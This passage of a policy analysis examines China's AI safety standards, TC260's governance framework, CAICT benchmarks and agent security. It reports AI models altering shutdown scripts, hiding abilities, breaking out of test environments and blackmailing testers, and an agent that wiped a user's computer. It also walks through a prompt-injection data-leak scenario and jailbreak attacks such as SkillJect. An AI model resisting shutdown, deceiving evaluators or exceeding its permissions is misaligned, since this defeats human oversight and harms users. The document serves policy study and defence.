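The standard's weakness is that it sets one pass rate for all 31 risks together. A model could fail all 50 questions about promoting terrorism in a bank of 2,000 and still pass the written test, because it would lose only about 2.5 points. It could also pass the refusal test after wrongly answering all 20 questions on that risk, because they make up 4% of a bank of 500 and the model may wrongly answer 5%. An official questioning the model directly would probably notice such a gap.

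Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one prompt in 10,000 draws out workable instructions for a nerve agent, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of missing the failure. The company would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it did appear in the test, it would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as an insulting remark about pensioners.

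### What the test leaves out

The standard measures how a model usually responds to single questions, so even a larger sample would not make it a test for dangerous capabilities. A capability evaluation is designed to find the most a model can do, for instance at breaking into a computer network, when given expert prompting, software tools and repeated attempts. A model could refuse 95% of forbidden questions and still have the knowledge to help with a weapon. A skilled user might extract that knowledge, or someone with the weights might unlock it by removing the safeguards.

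GB/T 45654-2025 has no provision on weapons or loss of control. Some of the 31 risks could cover related topics. For example, a company could write questions about explosives under terrorism, or about poisons under harm to health. But the standard doesn't require the company to find out whether the answers would actually work.

The test also does not cover a model while it is used only inside the company that built it. The Measures exempt development and internal use, so a laboratory could train a much stronger model and let it write code and run experiments for months, and the CAC would not require a test until the laboratory offered the model to the public.

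How the rules apply to open weights is less certain. The Measures regulate services, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers one through an interactive or programmable interface. On a plain reading, a developer that posts weights for download and runs no public service in China does not have to file. The large Chinese developers usually run a chatbot, so their main models go through the test anyway. But the approval concerns the service in China and gives the CAC no control over a copy that someone abroad has downloaded and retrained.

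### The missing sentence on long-term risks

TC260-003 did mention some of these dangers. It said providers "shall" pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on its possible use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence was worded as mandatory but had almost no practical force. It is in chapter 4 of TC260's document, and the self-assessment covers chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could ignore the sentence and still report that it met every requirement.

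The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the May 2024 draft of the national standard, dropped the sentence on long-term risks that its predecessor had included three months earlier. In its place is an overview covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final 2025 version has no sentence on long-term risks either. TC260 may still have been concerned about these risks, since its governance framework addressed them in September 2024, and a general call for caution fits badly in a standard made up of items a reviewer can check. But the only document tied to a compulsory test now contains less on frontier risk than its predecessor.

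### Reliance on researchers, and the case for extending the test

Apart from the content test, China's rules for frontier AI depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. In her account, the rules do not require regular red-teaming. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports on her interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

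She is well placed to know, because she is listed among the main drafters of both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025, and her university is among the drafting organisations. Her account is also compatible with the tests above. Some of their questions are designed to provoke bad answers, which is a mild form of attack, but no provision requires anyone to regularly attack a model as persistently as a real adversary would.

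In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI research. But as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) explains, China gives the institutions themselves the main responsibility for such review.

After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and find the existing rules burdensome. They based this on conversations at a single event, but if they are right, a laboratory has little reason to run a dangerous-capability test that no rule requires, and its researchers cannot report dangers they have not tested for.

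The more hopeful view is that China has already built the difficult part. The CAC can keep a model off the market, test it with questions before release and demand details of its training, and companies are used to all three. Sheehan notes that regulators have already extended such tools from online information to labelling, companion chatbots and agents. In *China Daily* in April 2026, Zhang herself defends this "small, fast and targeted" approach to rulemaking, in which the state responds to risks as they emerge instead of starting with a comprehensive plan.

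There is a fairly strong argument for adding weapons and cyberattacks to the list of risks tested in models offered to the public. TC260 could set a separate limit for each, so that one dangerous answer would not be averaged out. Turning TC260-003 into a national standard took 14 months, so a revision by 2028 would be realistic. The CAC would also have to bring in testers from other institutes who can tell whether dangerous instructions would work or only look plausible.

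The CAC could extend its tools to labels, companion chatbots and consumer agents without changing what triggers a review, because these all involve products. But the government would have to amend the Measures or write a new law to cover internal models before release. The filing system lets the CAC withhold approval from a service but gives it no power to stop a training run.

Regulators would also have to decide which models should take the harder test. GB/T 45654-2025 sets no threshold for capability or computing power, and its minimum of 1,000 questions applies to both a frontier model and a small company's customer-service chatbot.

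## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and its grading of risk

Another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, includes weapons misuse and loss of control, which the pre-release test hardly covers. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. The voluntary framework lists AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures, and since 2025 it has also included a method for grading risks.

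### Status and versions

In its announcement of version 2.0 (translated by Geopolitechs), the CAC called the framework a TC260 technical document, which ranks well below a national standard. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST issued in 2023. They expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster.

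The framework is not binding, but regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, says Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent and application risks; the idea of grading AI systems |
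| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Secondary risks; five levels of risk; principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | More on agents and on robots and other AI with a physical body |

(Geopolitechs describes three classes of risk in version 1.0 as well. China Daily and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* both date the third class to version 2.0.)

The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs likens that version to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, including the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

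### What changed on the most severe risks

According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 treated loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware and escaped human control. Version 2.0 was more practical. In it, TC260 put human control at the top of its new principles for trustworthy AI, wrote that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 singles out agents that act outside human control as a prominent risk and calls for research into agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

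The largest change on chemical and biological weapons came in version 2.0. The first version had mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain weapons knowledge. A year later, TC260 described how terrorists might do this using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models are trained on dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses.

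TC260 proposed excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This would help only partly, because a model that can search for documents may find the same material after training.

The preface to version 3.0, which sets out the past year's new risks, does not mention these weapons. But officials have not dropped the subject. Four days before the release, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from combining AI with biology.

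According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that a flaw in a base model could spread to every product built on it, and that open weights could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Its countermeasure was limited to stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

Version 3.0 warns that safeguards on open models can be removed, but it also criticizes closed models. TC260 writes that developers of closed models design the safeguards on their own, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, and a document that treated openness mainly as a danger would have conflicted with that practice.

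Version 3.0 gives AI-driven cyberattacks their own category and lists three risks. The first is that people with little skill can launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system because that would help it finish.

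### The three classes of risk in version 3.0

Inherent risks come from defects in the models, algorithms, data and computing systems themselves. For example, an attacker could plant false documents in the database that a company's chatbot consults, and the chatbot would then give users wrong answers.

Application risks arise when people use AI, either because they misuse it or because it fails. For example, a warehouse robot might misjudge where a worker is standing after a sudden change in the light, and hit him.

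Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Version 2.0 gave the example of falling demand for traditional labour. TC260 also counts the possibility that AI escapes human control as a secondary risk.

The framework divides loss of control among three classes of risk. A model that refuses to shut down is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack is an application risk, and AI that has escaped human control is a secondary risk. The division makes some sense, because a developer can test for the first two before release and nobody can safely test for the third. But a company that used the classes as a checklist could easily treat a refusal to shut down as an ordinary software defect and miss its connection to AI escaping human control.

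The classes also show how broad *anquan* is. The inherent risks TC260 lists include poisoned data, faulty chips, and export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software.

### Models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities or break out of tests

TC260 writes in version 3.0 of the framework that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system privileges and outside resources without permission, and get around security protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

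A box in the text describes models altering shutdown scripts and deliberately lowering their test performance, with some concealing what they had done. In another case, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside it.

TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses that incident and also one involving a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which breached a test environment.

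The cases come from industry reports, not TC260's own tests, and the box gives no figures for how often models behave this way. TC260 still concludes from them that such behaviour puts the validity of safety evaluations in question. If a model can recognise a test and change its answers, a good score may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The same doubt applies to the pre-release test, because it relies on a model's answers to questions that look like test questions.

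TC260's broadest worry is AI that improves itself. The preface describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can predict and control. The Korea Times summary of Thorbecke's column says TC260 warned that AI "may" show such a trend, but the Chinese text says AI has already shown it.

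The preface calls only for attention and vigilance in response. Self-improvement would begin with a laboratory's internal models, which the CAC's filing rules do not cover.

### How the grading works

Version 2.0 grades a risk by three factors: the application scenario (what people use the system for), the level of intelligence (how capable and autonomous the system is), and the scale of application (how widely people use it). SESEC gives the resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

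Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, calls for regulators and companies to match their measures to the grade, and still has an appendix on grading principles. The five levels therefore probably carry over unchanged. In Chinese, the grading appendix is three pages long, and the appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine.

Sheehan and Singer call the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. A bank regulator, for instance, might decide that any system that approves loans poses at least a considerable risk.

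For example, an assessor could score two systems on each factor from 1 to 5, to match the five levels. The first system drafts emails for a furniture shop, and an employee checks each one before sending it. The second is an agent that switches power lines across a province without waiting for approval. The systems, the scores and the two ways of combining them are all invented.

| | Furniture shop assistant | Power grid agent |
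|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 1 (emails about sofas) | 5 (electricity supply) |
| Level of intelligence | 2 (drafts text) | 4 (plans and acts alone) |
| Scale of application | 1 (40 employees) | 4 (30 million residents) |
| Grade by average score | 1.3, low | 4.3, major |
| Grade by highest score | 2, moderate | 5, extremely serious |

Any sensible assessor would rate the grid agent as far riskier than the shop assistant, so the method separates easy cases well. But each system's grade changes by a full level depending on the rule used to combine the scores. For the grid agent, that could decide whether a regulator asks for extra monitoring or refuses to allow the system.

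### Whether a grade could tell a developer to stop

A newly trained frontier model that only 200 of the laboratory's own researchers use might score 5 for intelligence, 2 for its scenario and 1 for scale. These scores average 2.7, which rounds to 3, a considerable risk and the middle level. If the highest score set the grade instead, the model would be an extremely serious risk.

Averaging the three factors works poorly for a new model because two of them describe how people use a system, and a new model has few users and no settled purpose. Its abilities could still be dangerous, for instance if someone stole the weights or the model escaped its test environment. The three factors are much better suited to deciding whether to deploy a system in a hospital or a power grid than to deciding whether to continue training.

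The framework is voluntary, so no grade can oblige a developer to stop. The grading factors do not include a recommended stopping point either. To recommend one, TC260 would need to name a dangerous ability, a test for it and the result at which work should pause, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does with its red lines. The closest principle in version 3.0 calls for timely measures against risks to human survival, but does not specify who should act or when.

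Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its grading method into a formal standard, titled *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "application" suggests that the standard will cover products, in which case an unreleased model may get no grade.

### The guide to AI emergencies

TC260 released its practice guide on AI emergency response on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. The framework's grades estimate a risk in advance, whereas the guide deals with incidents that have already happened. According to Concordia AI, it covers three types:

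- content security incidents, in which a service produces illegal or harmful material, including hacking techniques
- data security incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoning
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it fails.

A company judges an incident's severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Of the four levels, level 1 is the most severe, for example large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and level 4 is a general incident. The framework numbers its levels in the opposite direction, starting with low risk.

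The guide tells companies to form response teams, hold drills and monitor a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic. Once an incident begins, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they review the causes afterwards. Concordia AI notes that these procedures closely follow China's existing rules for cybersecurity incidents.

The incident types and severity criteria fit frontier risks badly. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server abroad and does nothing further for a week. It has published no illegal content, leaked no customer data and attacked no service, so the company would struggle to choose a type. The severity would also look low because the incident has caused no business loss or visible social harm yet, even though an engineer would probably regard it as the most alarming event of the year.

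Concordia AI is more hopeful about the long run, arguing that response teams and reporting channels built for ordinary incidents could later handle more dangerous ones. That seems right, since a company that already knows whom to call will lose less time. But its staff would still need a definition of which incidents to report.

### A forecast of rules or a statement of principle

Sheehan and Singer argue for reading the framework as a forecast. They argue that its main audience is domestic, although TC260 publishes it in both Chinese and English. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 at the cybersecurity week, and that China took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. TC260 also drafted a plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and they point out that the plan's labelling standards took effect within a year of its drafting.

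The labelling standard is weaker evidence than the grading standard. Its draft came out in the same month as version 1.0, so the framework recorded a rule already in preparation. The grading standard follows directly from a method introduced in version 2.0.

Xi Jinping has also begun to use similar language. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and of loss of control, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. This was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. According to the same commentary, neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community.

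Others attach less significance to the framework. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cites version 2.0 as a sign that the government has raised severe risks for consideration but has not settled its view of them. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that, after that version appeared, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Version 3.0 calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

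The framework's release also did not signal a willingness to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier development worldwide that month, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. But this comment is weak evidence about domestic rules, because a government can reject a foreign proposal and still regulate its own laboratories.

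Officials' remarks about testing are a better guide to what comes next. In China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and regulators' spot checks.

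Stronger guardrail tests could reduce weapons misuse, but none of the gaps Wang named concerns models that resist shutdown or deceive their evaluators. The framework is therefore a fairly good guide to future standards on grading, agents and the security of AI components, where drafting has begun or officials have said what is missing. On loss of control, it has so far mostly listed TC260's concerns, and its three editions have not yet led to a compulsory test.

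## CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark and its results

In February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's testing institute, added loss of control to the AI Safety Benchmark, a voluntary test it has run with the industry alliance AIIA since April 2024. CAICT publishes results about once a quarter. So far they mostly concern everyday failures, such as invented facts, and how readily coding models write attack software.

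### How a round works

A round starts with a public call. In early 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the year's first batch of assessments, as ChinAI reported that March. Its five categories included tests for coding models, platforms for developing large models, and AI smartphones.

Signing up for the safety tests probably takes little effort. For a similar assessment of AI customer-service platforms, CAICT asked applicants to scan a QR code and fill in a form by 30 June 2026.

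CAICT scheduled the safety tests for June and July. To build the coding test, for example, the testers took fragments of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky requests and then applied known techniques for getting a model to comply. The test set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 attack methods, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on AI safety governance.

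Scoring depends on the subject. To find hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), CAICT recommends comparing answers with authoritative sources or a database of standard answers, and also checking for answers that contradict what the user wrote. The score is the share of bad answers. CAICT also graded each coding model overall as controllable, low, medium or high risk, though the cut-offs are unclear.

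After the tests, CAICT issues certificates and publishes results, usually on one subject at a time and without naming the companies. A certificate would be of little use to a company unless it named the company, so companies that do well can presumably advertise their results while those that do badly remain anonymous.

### Why companies take part

According to the experts cited earlier, commercial advantage is the main reason. AIIA increases that advantage because its many members from outside the AI industry are likely customers for the models being tested. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, may have few other ways to compare suppliers.

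Developers can also use the tests to prepare for the compulsory review, fixing any weaknesses they find before officials at the Cyberspace Administration ask similar questions. CAICT's January report describes AIIA's testing as a way to help companies stay within compliance limits.

AIIA also gives CAICT access to the industry. More than 30 organisations launched the benchmark with CAICT through the alliance. The security news site Secrss (2025) reported that Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, and that CAICT plans to use testing to help put AIIA members' safety commitments into practice. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT probably has strong influence over Chinese AI companies because of its leading role in the alliance. Companies that want a say in future industry standards also have a reason to stay on good terms with CAICT, which drafts many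 of them.

### The 2024 benchmark and version 2.0

CAICT's original benchmark covers more than 30 types of risk in three areas: legal bottom lines and red lines, data security, and social ethics. By January 2026 the test data had passed a million items, and the testers used more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

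The first version already touched on frontier risk. According to ChinAI, its topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Such questions can show whether a model expresses a wish for power or hostility to people, but its answers are weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's servers.

Version 2.0 covers much more. *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul of the evaluations yet and lists three new dimensions:

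- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains
- safety in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and of the platforms that run them.

(CAICT's own report counts five dimensions in total and *AI Safety in China #26* counts six. The difference is probably that CAICT treats agents as part of application safety.)

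CAICT's January report describes two methods of testing models for deception, which it credits to research groups abroad. In "honeypot" evaluations, testers disguise a test as a routine task to see whether a model reveals abilities it would otherwise hide. In the other method, testers confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to the setting.

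Most of the new material still seems untested, at least in public. The table matches the published rounds to the parts of version 2.0 by subject.

| Part of version 2.0 | Results published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Content | First benchmark (April 2024), hallucinations (2025), probably sycophancy (third quarter of 2026) |
| Protection against attacks | Nine multimodal and seven language models (fourth quarter of 2024) |
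| Applications and agents | 15 coding models (2025), agents on users' own devices (first quarter of 2026) |
| Sectors | None known |
| Frontier safety | None known, apart from related questions in April 2024 |

### Hallucinations and flattery

ChinAI reports that all 15 models in one set of results had hallucination rates above 10%, though the rates varied widely. CAICT's January report likewise gives rates above 10% for language models, and above 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. These rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they do not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is false.

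The newest known round tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of the facts or its own principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models were sycophantic 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5% of the time. Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5%, and one was in between. The average therefore describes almost none of the models, and a buyer would want to know which group a product belongs to.

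This round does not fill the gap in the frontier dimension. Sycophancy resembles deception in that the model gives an answer other than its best one, but praising a bad business plan is very different from hiding hacking ability from a tester.

### The coding-model test

CAICT's most informative published test covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the evaluations in July 2025 and published the full results with a longer report on 24 November.

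The testers checked whether a model could malfunction, for example by writing faulty code for an innocent user, and whether someone could misuse it to write malware. They used three formats: writing code from a description (text-to-code), rewriting existing code (code-to-code) and explaining code in words (code-to-text).

| Overall grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
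| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT did not say publicly which company's models got which grade. But only four models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk.

Writing code from a description was the most dangerous format. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of malicious requests in the rewriting test. CAICT considered code-to-text less open to misuse, although models also made mistakes in that format.

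A user who keeps trying would have a higher chance of success than these single-attempt rates. If each attempt had an independent 9.5% chance of producing ready-to-use harmful code, ten attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.905¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once may well refuse it again. But the user can also switch to a weaker model, and all the models tested were free to download.

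The overall grades are harder to interpret than the rates because they combine malfunction with misuse, so a model could score badly partly because it writes buggy software. The test also measures whether a model agrees to produce harmful code and whether the code works, which is closer to a capability evaluation than anything in the compulsory test. It does not show whether a model could break into a well-defended network by itself, as the best models of late 2026 can.

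### DeepSeek R1 and the risks of visible reasoning

CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, also tested DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They tested the full version, with 671 billion parameters, and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

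The finding matters because a company may filter only the final answer. A model might list the steps for making a poison in its reasoning and then refuse to give them in its answer, but a user who can read the reasoning would still see them. The 6% figure is weak evidence of how often that would happen, because "sensitive" can cover politics as well as poisons and ChinAI gives no matching figure for the final answers.

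CAICT also tested a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name. CAICT reported that the model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under inducement attacks, in which a tester tries to talk a model into a forbidden answer. That means the rate tripled, but ChinAI quotes the figure without a baseline, so the rate could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with ordinary questions or with an older model. The figure suggests little more than that the model was easy to manipulate.

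CAICT's report also covers a weakness in R1 that researchers at Peking University found. A short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, a structure in computer science, could leave the model reasoning without end. Random characters sometimes had the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to tie up a provider's computers at very little cost.

### How CAICT ranks loss of control

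The coding results came out alongside a 58-page report on AI safety, in which CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

CAICT gives high priority to severe, likely harms that current systems already cause. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Self-awareness and loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence get "medium-low priority" because CAICT considers the technology immature and the harm very severe but unlikely soon. Risks such as those from proof-of-concept applications get the lowest priority.

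A testing body has limited staff and money, and coding models were already producing attack code, so it made sense to test them first. The weak point is the treatment of immature technology, because tests for technology that does not yet exist will take the longest to develop, even though it is less likely to cause harm soon. If CAICT waits until loss of control looks likely, it may not have a reliable test when it needs one. The report's call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation partly addresses this problem.

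The evidence also suggested a less remote risk than "medium-low" implies. CAICT's January report cites a test by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried to blackmail its testers 84% of the time. These were artificial scenarios, and CAICT's ranking concerned the loss of control over much more capable systems. But agents broke out of real test environments in July 2026, eight months after the ranking, so the near-term estimate now looks too low for the early stages of loss of control.

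The November report does not cover weapons at all. AI Safety in China calls this surprising, since Yu Xiaohui had spoken publicly about the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report does note that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. Less than three months later, Version 2.0 partly changed that, at least in its design.

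### A second benchmark under the same ministry

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre announced a benchmark in July 2026. Chen reports that the notice appeared on a Monday and gave companies and experts until Tuesday to apply. The short deadline suggests that the centre already knew who its partners would be.

The plan has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its methods include stress tests, human oversight and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

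The new benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the compulsory pre-release test. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the centre said it wanted to support industrial compliance. The benchmark therefore looks mainly like a standard platform for checking the risks that companies already have to test for. CAICT's version 2.0 is more ambitious because it includes deception and loss of control, which are not among the new benchmark's six dimensions.

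It is uncertain how the two will fit together. CAICT's sycophancy test in the third quarter of 2026 drew on a 2026 evaluation framework for the field the industry ministry oversees, which suggests some coordination from above. The ministry could keep CAICT's benchmark for new risks and use the centre's for routine checks, or it could let both institutes compete for the same companies, in which case buyers would have two certificates to compare.

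### What the results are worth

The most serious weakness is that the results are anonymous. A hospital cannot avoid the two high-risk coding models if it does not know which they are, and their developers face little public pressure to fix them. Developers seldom publish safety results themselves either. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the business magazine China Economic Review reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

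CAICT may keep its results anonymous so that companies keep cooperating. If it named the worst models, companies could stop registering, and it would learn less about the products that matter most. This is a reasonable defence for closed models, which testers can examine in depth only with the developer's help. It is weaker for the 15 coding models, which anyone could download. CAICT could have tested them without the companies' permission, notified the developers, and published the names a few months later.

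Because entry is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay away, so the average result for models that enter may be better than the industry average. Open weights also limit this bias, as long as CAICT picks some of the models itself. It is unclear how many of the models in its quarterly rounds came from companies that applied.

The benchmark's defenders can point to its regular updates. When ChinAI checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025, it called CAICT's "the clear standout". SuperCLUE-Safety launched in September 2023, and its developers had last added a batch of models in January 2024, although they had since published a separate security benchmark with the police ministry's Third Research Institute. Flames, a values test developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, still showed results from December 2023.

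Jeffrey Ding also complained in his ChinAI newsletter that CAICT's scope was shrinking, because its May 2025 update covered only hallucinations. He later withdrew the criticism after finding the detailed work on coding models, but he may have conceded too much. *AI Safety in China #26* lists hallucinations and coding as the only subjects of CAICT's published results in 2025, still far fewer than in the original benchmark.

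The benchmark covers different subjects in different quarters, such as hallucinations in one and sycophancy in another, which makes it hard to tell whether the same models are getting safer. CAICT accepts part of this criticism in its January report, saying that China has no authoritative, unified system of safety tests and that results from different organisations are hard to compare. It blames weak cooperation within the industry and calls for more companies to help build the tests.

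More participants would help with test data and with specialised fields such as medicine, but CAICT can only compare results over time if it repeats the same core tests. Its coding results are now more than a year old. Another round on current models, with the same attack methods and some new questions, would show whether the 32.7% figure has risen or fallen.

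## Standards and tests for AI agents

CAICT's first published results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the agents produced little harmful text, but that many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The newsletter gives no failure rates, so it is unclear what share of the agents had this problem.

The result is consistent with how China has tested models so far. For three years, developers have prepared models for a filing test that scores the text they generate. Standards for the actions models take, such as handling files or using bank accounts, are much newer.

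### Why agents need their own tests

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act on a bad answer before the user has a chance to reject it. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) reports a case that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described at a computing conference. One of his students asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. A test of the agent's written output would not have caught this, because the harm came from its actions.

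An agent's permissions can also change after a test. 虎嗅网's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026) describes an agent that can only read email in the morning, gains a plug-in for sending email in the afternoon and gets access to a payment system a week or so later. The product is still the same, but it can do far more damage. Opening a weather page and paying a supplier five million yuan may both be "tool calls" in the software, so a tester has to look at the consequences of each call.

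An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also carry a planted instruction from one task into another. A tester who starts a new session for each question will miss this.

Small errors also add up over a long task. At a Shanghai forum in September 2026, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, Wei Tao, warned about agents that make the wrong decision only 2% of the time (Southern Metropolis Daily, *如何管行为、管关系？*, 2026). Such an agent would score 98% on a test of single decisions, but over a task with 50 decisions it would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong if errors were independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Many such errors would be harmless.

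### From a hidden instruction to a data leak

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, where an attacker has added invisible text instructing any AI that reads the page to send the user's customer list to an outside address. A company can try to stop this attack, called a prompt injection, at several points. Most of the safeguards below appear in a guide to AI assistants that Xinhua's website published with CAICT and others in June 2026.

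1. **Reading.** The agent loads the page, and the hidden text enters the model's input along with the worker's request. A filter can remove invisible text and mark web content as material to read, never as orders.
2. **Planning.** The model mistakes the hidden text for part of its job and plans to send the list. A separate check can compare the plan with what the worker asked for.
3. **Memory and files.** The agent looks for the list in its notes and the company's files. If each session is isolated and the agent can open only what the task requires, it will find nothing.
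4. **Tool call.** The agent asks the email program to send the list. A gateway outside the model can check the recipient and block the message.
5. **Execution.** If the gateway lets the request through, a sandbox with no outside connection can still stop it, as can a rule that a person must approve any transfer of customer data.
6. **Afterwards.** Logs help an administrator trace the instruction to the web page, cancel the agent's email access and delete anything the attack left in its memory.

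The first two safeguards are the least reliable because they depend on software recognising a malicious sentence. Wei cited research in which people could get around about 80% of prohibitions written in ordinary language. Attackers can also disguise their instructions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes SkillJect, an automated attack that hides malicious code in the plug-ins of coding agents and adds innocent-looking instructions to run it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for crude attempts.

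Alibaba Cloud sells a gateway that checks every tool call an AI agent makes against a company's rules, and the agent cannot override the result. Such a gateway does not need to determine why an agent is trying to send a file.

### OpenClaw

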